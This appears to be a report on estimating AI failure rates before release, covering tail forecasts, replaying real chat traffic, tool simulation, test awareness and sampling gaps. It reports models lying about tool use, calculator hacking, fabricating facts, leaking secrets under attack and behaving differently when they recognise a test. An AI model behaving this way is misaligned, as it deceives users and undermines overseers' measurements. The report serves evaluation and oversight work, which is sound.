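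The missing-inputs term always makes the forecast too low. Suppose a kind of query makes up a share ε of the population. The chance that an evaluation set of M queries has none of them, while a deployment of n has at least one, is

(1 − ε)^M · [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]

A kind of query that makes up 1 in 10,000 queries has about a 90% chance of being absent from an evaluation of 999 queries but present in a deployment of 100,000. If the model fails on half of such queries, the worst-query risk is at least 50%, but the forecast in the worked example would still be 8.3%. The true failure rate would be about 59 per million instead of 9. No method of fitting the line can correct this, because the ten highest scores contain no information about the missing kind.

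#### Eleven models on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, the public chat collection. They scored each prompt by the chance that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the actual worst probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones.

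These forecasts used only 44 evaluation prompts, and the factors come from each model's least favourable deployment size, so the factors shouldn't be taken as typical errors. With 5,000 evaluation prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, forecasts for four of five other measures on WildChat, including response length and toxicity, were too high on average. Three of these measures seemed to be approaching an upper limit that the line didn't account for. An auditor therefore can't assume that forecasts will err in a particular direction.

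### Training a model so that its failures are easier to forecast

The shape of the tail depends on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of tasks into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, forecast the worst deployment scores from the evaluation set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. To discourage the model from becoming predictable by failing more often, their main method uses only the parts of each adjustment that would lower a risk score.

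In one test, Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. The researchers designed the game so that a sample of 44 prompts would usually contain none of the most effective attacks. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold. Training the model directly to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards without changing the model, each reduced the error less than sixfold. The highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as with direct training.

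In a second test, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. The new training reduced the squared forecast error 14-fold, while training the agent to do better at the task reduced it 15-fold. With a later correction to the forecast, the reductions were 52-fold for the new training and 26-fold for the task training.

The training's side effects depend on how carefully the developer limits other changes to the model. An earlier version of the password training, which lacked the rule that blocks increases in risk, made the forecast more accurate but raised the highest leak probability from about 0.11 to over 0.5. In early runs on WildChat, the forecasts improved but the models broke. The researchers checked three, and none gave a usable reply to any of 16 ordinary prompts. The penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour applied to the first token of the model's reasoning, while the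 risk score used the first token of its reply.

A gentler version of the training fixed this, and its models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. It improved forecasts less, reducing squared errors 4.4-fold in the password game and 3.2-fold on WildChat. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of WildChat prompts.

Training against a risk score can also make the score less informative, since the model might learn to leak the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a harder version of the game by reading 8,064 longer replies from each model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. This is reassuring for the password game, but they have trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly on synthetic tasks. An outside auditor could not use the method. It makes most sense for a developer who will need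 many later forecasts from small samples, because the training needs risk scores for sets as large as the deployment being simulated.

### What the forecast adds to a zero-failure bound

The forecast can distinguish between models that a pass-or-fail test would rate the same. Suppose a second model's ten highest elicitation probabilities run from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 100 million, also along a line, as in the worked example. Each model would have a more than 99% chance of completing 999 single runs without a failure, and the auditor would then report the same 0.3% bound for both. For 100,000 queries, the forecast worst-query risk is 8.3% for the model in the worked example and about 1 in 130,000 for the second.

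The forecast requires the auditor to assume that the tail is straight and that the sample includes the worst kinds of query, and to measure very small probabilities accurately. The zero-failure bound needs only random sampling and correct grading. It would still be valid if 1 in 10,000 queries belonged to a kind missing from the sample that failed half the time, because the true rate of about 0.006% would be well below the 0.3% bound. The bound also has a stated confidence level, while the forecast is a single best guess. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among future improvements. It therefore seems sensible to report both, and to treat the forecast as evidence about which model or behaviour needs more testing.

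Both methods require the evaluation queries to come from the same population as the queries the model receives in use. Jones and colleagues did not test the case where the populations differ, and they warn that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations can be almost identical by common measures of overall difference and still have very different worst cases, so a general comparison of the two sets of queries offers little assurance that a forecast will hold.

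An auditor can allow for a limited difference between the evaluation set and real use by forecasting for a larger deployment. If queries above any high score are at most ten times as common in use as in the evaluation set, the forecast for a million queries covers a deployment of 100,000. In the worked example, this raises the worst-query risk from 8.3% to 22%. The factor of ten is a guess unless the auditor has data from real use.

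The straight-line assumption is easier to check. The auditor can forecast from a random 100 of the 999 queries and see whether the other 899 continue the line. But this tests only a ninefold extrapolation, and a kind of query missing from all 999 will be missing from both parts.

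## Estimating rates by replaying deployment traffic

A developer preparing to release a new model usually has a large stock of realistic test cases from months of conversations between users and the old model. The developer can have the new model write the next reply in those conversations and count the failures, a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested it on the company's GPT-5-series models by comparing forecast failure rates with the rates in real traffic after release.

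### The procedure

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete everything after it. The part that remains is the prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real service.
3. Run an automated search over the replies for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking.
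4. Add any new kinds to the list and freeze a grader for each one. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast failure rate.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and report how close the forecasts were.

Suppose someone asked the old model for the prices of three flights, got an answer, and then asked for the total in euros. If the draw picks the second message, the new model receives the conversation up to and including that message, with the old model's answer left in, and writes only the reply giving the total.

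Every eligible message has the same chance of selection, so the sample needs no weights. The resulting rate describes single replies, not whole conversations.

Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the failure rate when model X replies to prefixes from model Y's traffic, and r(X) for the rate in X's own traffic after release. Sampling the prefixes at random supports conclusions about r(X → Y). Forecasting r(X) from the result also requires assuming that people will have similar conversations with the new model and that the replay runs the model under the same conditions as the real service. Each replay stops after one reply because simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

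### What the researchers measured

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after automatically removing identifying information. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data, excluding business customers and several other groups. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Having traffic from four successive models let the researchers forecast three releases.

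The study tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine mostly concerned honesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 graded every reply, and for the second group it could also read the model's reasoning. Because the same graders were used for the forecasts and the later measurements, their false alarms could appear in both, so a close match does not prove that either rate is correct.

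The team compared the forecasts with those from two simpler methods. One assumes that the new model will fail at the same rate as the old one. The other uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a collection of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For each kind of disallowed content, the team fitted a line, on log scales, relating three earlier models' scores on these prompts to their failure rates in real traffic, then used it to convert GPT-5.4's score into a forecast.

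### Forecasting the direction of change

A developer may first want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Replay could be compared with difficult prompts for nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 changes over three releases. The real rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 of these. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

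Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism. Every model passed all of the extremism prompts, so the scores could not predict any change. Excluding extremism, replay correctly predicted 9 of 10 changes and the difficult prompts 7 of 10. Replay's one miss was on sexual content from GPT-5.2, where it predicted a decrease but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

Replay got the direction right for eight of the 14 smaller changes, and the difficult prompts did for nine, so neither did much better than a coin toss. Small changes matter less, though, and chance alone can reverse their apparent direction. Across all 20 categories, including those with no difficult prompts, replay got the direction right for 84% of the large changes.

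### Forecasting the rates themselves

Williams and colleagues mostly measure accuracy by how many times too high or too low a forecast was:

error = max(forecast/actual, actual/forecast)

If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both off by a factor of two. A count of zero would make the error infinite, so the researchers add half a failure and half a success to every count, as Choi and colleagues did with their pilot samples. Zero failures in 200,000 replies then becomes a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

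OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5-fold. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a log scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some failures are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from about 2 to over 300 per 100,000. The published figures for that model alone give a correlation of 0.88 between its actual rates and the forecasts, and 0.87 between its actual rates and GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

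The forecasts were very good for some categories and poor for others, as these examples show (rates are per 100,000 replies).

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of forecast | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | none | 1.6-fold |
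| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21-fold | 3.2-fold |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replaying traffic predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became about three times as common. Sampling error can't explain this mistake. A forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases in 200,000 replies, which would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000.

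Replay did better at detecting that calculator hacking existed. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that their automated search would have caught it before release. It was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour that they knew of in this traffic, so the evidence that the search works comes from one fairly common failure.

#### No overall advantage over the old model's rates

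The main registered test asked whether the forecasts were more accurate than the old model's rates. It scored each one by how improbable it made the actual count:

score = −[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)]/N

Here p is the forecast, K the number of failures and N the number of replies in the new model's traffic. Lower scores are better. This measure gives more weight to common failures than the multiplicative error does. Compared with assuming no change, the 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts worsened the forecasts' score more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking did.

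Replay had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, the researchers went through every combination of keeping or reversing the sign of each category's difference, and counted how often the resulting average favoured replay at least as much as the real one did. This happened in 66% of combinations (p = 0.66), so the test does not support the claim that replay is more accurate overall.

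The result depends heavily on three categories. Replay did worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and better, by a similar margin, on lying about tools. Because there are only 20 categories and these three dominate the average, the test could easily miss a modest advantage.

Williams and colleagues put more emphasis on the 11 categories in which the rate changed at least 1.5-fold. Replay's estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight of these, but in only three of the other nine categories. Selecting categories this way favours replay, because the old rate is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold in each one selected.

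When deciding whether to rely on a forecast, a developer knows which forecasts differ from the old rates but not which rates will actually change. For GPT-5.4, five forecasts differed more than twofold from GPT-5.2's actual rate. Only two of the five were closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate than the old rate was, and in two others the rate moved in the opposite direction from the forecast. Five cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that a developer has reason to investigate a large forecast change before relying on it.

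Replay estimated rates more accurately than the difficult prompts did in six of nine categories, partly because difficult prompts can become uninformative as models improve. GPT-5.4 passed every difficult prompt on non-violent wrongdoing, so the forecast from those prompts was only 0.7 per 100,000. Replay forecast 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4.

### The preregistration and its corrections

The team registered its forecasts and statistical tests in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis later. It changed the forecasts once and corrected the comparison figures once.

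| Version | Replay better than old rates | p | Replay better than difficult prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before the team saw the results | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

In April the team filed new forecasts after making the replay more realistic. They kept the same categories, tests and measurement period, which ran from 7 to 21 days after release. Williams and colleagues state that nobody on the team looked at the results until 21 April.

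After looking at the results, the researchers found two mistakes. An error in the code for the difficult-prompt forecasts had made those forecasts less accurate. The researchers had also miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made it look like a much worse predictor of GPT-5.4's rate of 322.3. They report both corrections, which weakened the case for replay.

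The researchers also say that the final comparison with difficult prompts should not count as confirmatory, although p is below 0.05, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The only forecasts they filed before release were not significantly better than either alternative. The April forecasts are still a fair test of whether replay can predict results the researchers had not seen, but they are weaker evidence of how well a developer would have predicted them on the day of the release decision.

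### Separating replay errors from changes in traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real service, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. Once GPT-5.4 had traffic of its own, the researchers could separate the two by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own prefixes:

r(5.4 → 5.2)/r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4)/r(5.4)] · [r(5.4 → 5.2)/r(5.4 → 5.4)]

The left side compares the forecast with the actual rate. The first factor on the right compares replayed and real replies by the same model to the same kind of traffic, so it isolates the effect of the replay environment. The second factor compares GPT-5.4's replies to old and new prefixes, so it reflects both changes in what people ask and the effect of a different model having written the earlier replies in the old conversations.

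The two errors can offset each other, so a forecast's accuracy may be partly due to luck. For example, if the replay environment halves a failure rate and the old prefixes raise it 1.5-fold, the forecast is only 1.33-fold too low.

Most of the largest errors came from the replay environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The total error on calculator hacking was 21-fold, so the environment alone must have contributed at least a factor of eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT. They have since addressed this, which should help, but the published chat forecasts come from the older setup.

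A developer can look for environment errors before release by replaying traffic with the current model and comparing its simulated and real failure rates. GPT-5.2 produced 37.6 harassing replies per 100,000 in the simulation and 56.0 in real traffic. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio would have raised it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the actual 63.4. The same adjustment would have made the forecasts for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing worse, so developers still need a faithful replay.

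Failure rates also depend on traffic. They changed from week to week even when the model stayed the same, and for the median category this variation was larger than the difference between successive models. For the categories that varied most, the change of model had the larger effect. Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI changing ChatGPT's instructions, not from users. The researchers drew prefixes from a long period to get broad coverage, but they now think using only the latest traffic might have worked better.

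### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replay is much harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one run to read and edit files, run programs or contact other services. By the time of the replay, those files and services have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live versions could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict, such as leaking confidential data.

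OpenAI's solution is to have a second model write what each tool would have returned. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 was the new agent, and GPT-5.4 played the tools with four kinds of help:

- The original run, so that an identical call can get an identical result, including any errors.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can execute commands that need no outside access.
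- A searchable database of earlier tool calls and their results.
- Read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the team gave another copy of GPT-5.4 the start of a run and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. When the simulation was produced without the extra help, the model mistook it for the real one only 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

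This is a large improvement, especially because the real runs came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, so the judge could also have used differences between the agents to identify the simulated runs. But the result applies to one judge, built on the same model as the simulator, and a stronger judge might still find differences. The original run also becomes less useful when the new agent takes a very different path, and a new kind of failure may well occur on such a path.

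Comparing failure rates tests the simulation more directly. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding traffic, most categories had similar rates in the simulated and real runs, which OpenAI describes as "just about, within error bars". The team also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but does not report how often GPT-5.5 did so after its internal release. There is therefore good evidence that the tool simulation is realistic, but less evidence that it can forecast a new agent's failures.

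### Why replay makes tests harder to recognise

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which would make its measured failure rate too low. OpenAI notes that this awareness has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. Replayed conversations contain few of the usual signs of a test, because the messages come from people who wanted help.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's recognition of tests in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was real or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading the model.

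| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The conventional tests included school mathematics problems, coding tasks and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. The copy of GPT-5.2 that judged whether they were tests relied mostly on obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or instructions to write a file called solution.py. When it mistook real traffic for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

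All three rates were slightly lower in replay than in real use. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this may be because a replay without simulated tools gives models fewer reasons to suspect a test, such as a tool failing or a file changing unexpectedly. If so, a more realistic replay would bring the rates closer together.

This experiment replayed GPT-5.2 on its own traffic, so it didn't check whether a new model would suspect a test after noticing that an older one wrote the earlier replies. The GPT-5.4 forecasts give some reassurance, because they used GPT-5.2's prefixes. The forecast was that GPT-5.4 would mention being tested in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 2.2. These measures can't detect a model that recognises a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, although the first measure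 shows that the conversations themselves offer few clues.

### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside auditors can run the same procedure on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 of these conversations at random, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write a new last reply, and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT traffic.

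Estimates from WildChat prefixes had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for prefixes from recent ChatGPT traffic. This is surprisingly good, given that the WildChat conversations were two or three years old. WildChat was much less useful for comparing models. Predictions of which of two models would fail less often were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

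*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The rates estimated from WildChat had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of the estimates were within about a factor of 11 of them. Replaying WildChat revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although no model that people were talking to in 2023 behaved this way. A replay can therefore reveal a new model's behavior even when that behavior is absent from the old conversations.

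The largest errors, about 37 times those in the other categories, were in six categories connected with longer tasks and tools, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so the dataset has few situations where an agent could claim to have done work it hadn't.

An outsider would also lack some of what OpenAI's researchers had, including the model's private reasoning, which helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. In the three-model test, hiding this reasoning from the grader increased the average error in the honesty categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the five-model test, hiding it roughly tripled the error on concealed uncertainty.

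The researchers also ran the models with the same safety systems that ChatGPT uses. An auditor who tests a model through a developer's API may get a different combination of instructions, tools and filters. Without real traffic to compare against, the auditor can't tell whether an estimate is off by a factor of two or ten. The published errors are a rough guide for OpenAI's models but may not apply to other companies' models, partly because WildChat's users were talking to early ChatGPT models.

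For a broader comparison, Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four developers, and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages long artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked these models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). Both might be measuring something general about safety, but Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that ordinary faults such as overconfidence may drive Petri's overall scores. They acknowledge that a grader from OpenAI might favour OpenAI's models, though using an older OpenAI model as the grader barely changed the order.

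### What outside evaluators could see by late 2026

Recent traffic gives better estimates than WildChat, but only the developer has it. AI companies gave outside evaluators much more access during 2026, mostly to models and to records of training and testing.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports having two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire for its June evaluation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), also from METR, is based only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. With either kind of access alone, evaluators can't estimate how often a model fails in use.

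Anthropic has since given a METR team employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), adds that the team has company laptops and internal tools, and that Anthropic can require it to redact customer data from what it publishes. The team may therefore come across customer data, but that doesn't mean it has permission to draw a random sample of conversations.

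OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, covers four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of what the groups may see, which includes model versions, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. The first assessments focus on training and internal use. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

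The terms of access differ between groups. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal evaluations, safety documents, and transcripts of training and evaluation runs. Transluce can ask for more and will publish which requests OpenAI refuses. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project that includes the internal deployment of models. This project is the closest to the coding-agent replay, but OpenAI's employees are a very different population from its customers.

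Some of OpenAI's internal evaluations consist of real user prompts, so assessors who review them may read real conversations. But these are often chosen for their difficulty rather than sampled at random.

A developer could let outsiders estimate rates without showing them any conversations. The outside evaluator would choose the sampling rule and write the graders, and the developer would run the replay on its own computers and return only the counts. Williams and colleagues already publish only aggregate figures, so the counts would reveal little more about users than those figures do. The evaluator would still need a way to check that the developer had sampled from the whole log and run the graders unchanged.

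## What sampling toward deployment traffic misses

A random sample of real traffic shows what people ask a model now and how often it fails. It reveals little about rare uses, uses that have not started yet, or conversations the developer does not log.

### Arguments for and against traffic weights

The main argument for weighting by traffic is that the resulting rate reflects the harm users currently encounter. If a model fails on 10 of every 100,000 replies and writes a billion replies a week, it fails about 100,000 times a week. A developer can use that figure to decide which fault to fix first, or whether a new model would do less harm overall than the old one. They can't convert an average over invented test cases into the number of failures users encounter.

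The auditor also doesn't have to imagine what users might do. Williams and colleagues argue that sampling uniformly from traffic largely reduces the coverage problem to the simpler problems of drawing enough cases and recognising the failures among them.

Sampling in proportion to traffic can miss rare uses in which failures are severe. Suppose one request in a million asks an agent to change the settings of a water treatment plant, and the agent gets half of these wrong. These failures add only 0.5 per million to the overall failure rate, and a random sample of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including even one such request. A billion requests would include about 500 of these failures.

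Sampling from past traffic can also miss failures that come with new capabilities. If a developer lets its assistant make payments next month, last month's log contains no requests for payments. Old conversations can still reveal some new behaviour, as they did with calculator hacking, but only if they already include the situations that trigger it. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a large jump in a model's capabilities.

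Users also adapt to the model. Suppose 90% of the jobs people give a coding agent are small, and it fails on 1% of those and 20% of the large ones, for an overall failure rate of 2.9%. A new version halves both rates. Replaying the old traffic would give a forecast of 1.45%, which is correct for the old mix of jobs. But if people respond to the better agent by making half of their jobs large, the actual rate will be 5.25%, higher than before the improvement.

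If a model refuses a dangerous request, attackers reword it until something works, so traffic from before the release may contain few of the wordings that will matter most afterwards.

### Traffic left out of the frame

Even a developer with full access to its own systems may sample only part of its traffic. In their ChatGPT study, Williams and colleagues left out:

- users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models
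- Temporary Chats, a mode for conversations that users don't want to keep
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- the API, through which other companies build the models into their own products
- Codex, the coding agent
- OpenAI's own employees
- conversations with file attachments, which the team's software couldn't process

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates best describe the traffic left after these exclusions. Some of the exclusions protect privacy, but the excluded conversations probably differ from the others in ways that affect failure rates. For example, a model can misquote an attached contract only in a conversation with an attachment, and people may prefer Temporary Chats for questions about their health or legal troubles.

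#### How far undercoverage can move the rate

Suppose the frame covers a share c of the target population and the model fails on a share p of the cases in it. The failure rate among the missing cases could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate P must satisfy

cp ≤ P ≤ cp + (1 − c)

Even if the frame covers 98% of cases (c) and the measured failure rate (p) is 0.01%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.0098% to 2.01%. The upper limit is about 200 times the measured rate.

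Grading more cases from the frame can't narrow this range, so the auditor has to assume something about the missing cases or test some of them. The auditor could assume, for example, that the model fails on missing cases at most k times as often as on cases in the frame. The upper limit then becomes cp + (1 − c)kp.

| What the auditor assumes or does about the missing 2% | Upper limit on the overall rate |
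|---|---|
| Assumes nothing | 2.01% |
| Assumes the model fails there at most 100 times as often | 0.0298% |
| Assumes the model fails there at most 10 times as often | 0.0118% |
| Assumes the same failure rate as in the frame | 0.0100% |
| Tests 3,000 random missing cases and finds no failures | 0.0118% (95% confidence for the missing part) |

Testing 3,000 of the missing cases gives the same upper limit as assuming a factor of ten and is much easier to defend. The missing cases are only 2% of the total, so even a loose bound on their failure rate adds little to the overall figure.

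In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) study searches that select documents for review, such as those that lawyers run before a trial. They prove that no procedure that examines only the selected documents can give a useful bound on how many relevant ones the search missed. To rule out m or more missed documents among N₀ rejected ones, a reviewer must check a number of rejected documents roughly proportional to N₀/m. An AI auditor who has excluded 20,000 conversations would have to check about 2,800 of them, and find no failures, to rule out 20 or more failures among the 20,000 with 95% confidence.

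The auditor also needs to know c, the share of traffic that was excluded. A developer can count its excluded conversations without reading them, but an outsider has to rely on that count. If the exclusions removed half of all traffic, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.005% to about 50%. Even if excluded conversations failed at no more than ten times the measured rate, the overall rate could be as high as 0.055%, more than five times the measured rate.

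### Testing the log for completeness

Sometimes the auditor can't sample the excluded conversations, because a contract forbids it or nobody kept them. Financial auditors look for unrecorded sales by drawing a random sample of shipping documents and tracing each one to the ledger. If all 60 documents in the sample have matching entries, they can be 95% confident that at most 4.9% of shipments lack one. The shipping documents must come from a source that doesn't depend on the ledger, since a list printed from the ledger would match it perfectly.

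For an AI model, incident reports can serve the same purpose as the shipping documents. They might come from customer support, news stories, court filings or security researchers.

1. Collect reports from sources outside the log and confirm which ones describe real failures.
2. Trace each failure to its conversation and record whether the sampling procedure could have drawn it.
3. If it could not, record which exclusion was responsible.
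4. If it could, run the grader on the conversation and see whether it flags the failure.
5. Check whether the failure belongs to a kind already on the auditor's list.

Suppose the auditor confirms 150 failures in conversations the frame covers and 50 in conversations it excludes. If users were equally likely to report failures in both groups, the frame contains 75% of all failures. Dividing the 0.0098% from the example above by 0.75 gives an overall failure rate of about 0.0131%. The frame covers 98% of conversations but only 75% of failures, so the model must fail about 16 times as often outside the frame as inside it. The auditor can use this to estimate k instead of guessing it.

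The accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumption about reporting. Business customers with a support contract may report failures much more often than people who use a free app. The overall rate would be about 0.0105% if people outside the frame were five times as likely to report a failure, and about 0.026% if they were a fifth as likely. That range is still far narrower than one that reaches 2.01%.

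### Kinds of failure that have not appeared yet

Even if the sampling frame is complete, a sample can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a million random conversations include none is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 90%. A service with a billion conversations would have about 100 of these failures.

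#### OpenAI's detection threshold

Before examining GPT-5.4's real traffic, the OpenAI team calculated how common a new kind of misaligned behaviour would have to be for their search to find it. With about 700,000 conversations, the threshold was 2.86 per 100,000. The search found no new kind, so the team could conclude, with 95% confidence, that none occurred more often than that. The conclusion depends on three assumptions:

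- The sample is random.
- The search always discovers a new kind that appears at least ten times in the sample.
- There are at most ten new kinds.

The team allowed a 0.5% risk of missing each of ten kinds, to keep the total risk of missing any of them at 5%. A kind that appears on average 20 times in 700,000, or 2.86 times per 100,000, has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times in the 700,000.

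The limit of ten kinds hardly matters, since allowing 100 would raise the threshold only to about 3.4 per 100,000. The assumption about the search matters much more. If the search detected only one instance in ten, and had to detect ten to identify a new kind of failure, the threshold would be about 29 per 100,000. Calculator hacking is the only known case that tests the search. Even at the stated threshold, a new kind of failure could occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies without the search finding it.

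#### Estimating the chance of something new

An auditor can also estimate how often unseen kinds of failure will appear, without knowing what they are. The standard method, published by I. J. Good in 1953 and known as the Good-Turing estimate, uses the number of kinds seen exactly once:

chance that the next case is a new kind ≈ f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of cases. This works because a case's kind is missing from all the other cases only if that case is the only one of its kind, so f₁/n is the share of cases that would have been of a new kind if they had come last. For example, if 10,000 random conversations contain 40 failures of 15 kinds, and eight of those kinds appear once, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure is about 0.08%.

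*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of semi-random inputs to another program to find bugs. Each distinct route through the code counts as a kind. In one test, the fuzzer AFL ran on an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 routes had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new route was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and nearly 125 million inputs, only 95 routes had appeared exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the library. A first crash would count as a new kind, so the estimated chance that the next input would cause one was no higher than that.

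Estimating how many kinds remain unseen is harder. Böhme's formula, f₁²/(2f₂), also uses f₂, the number of kinds seen twice. At 12 hours it gave an estimate of about 1,430 undiscovered routes. AFL found only about 450 more in the rest of the week, and by then the estimated total was barely above the number found. The early estimate was therefore about three times too high, perhaps because AFL chooses new inputs partly from earlier results instead of drawing them independently.

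Böhme notes that the statistics cover only inputs the fuzzer can generate. An estimate from a traffic log likewise covers only what the log can contain. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the same estimate to attackers with similar or fewer resources than the tester and similar or less efficient tools, so a model that resists a week of testing may still fail against someone who spends a year on it.

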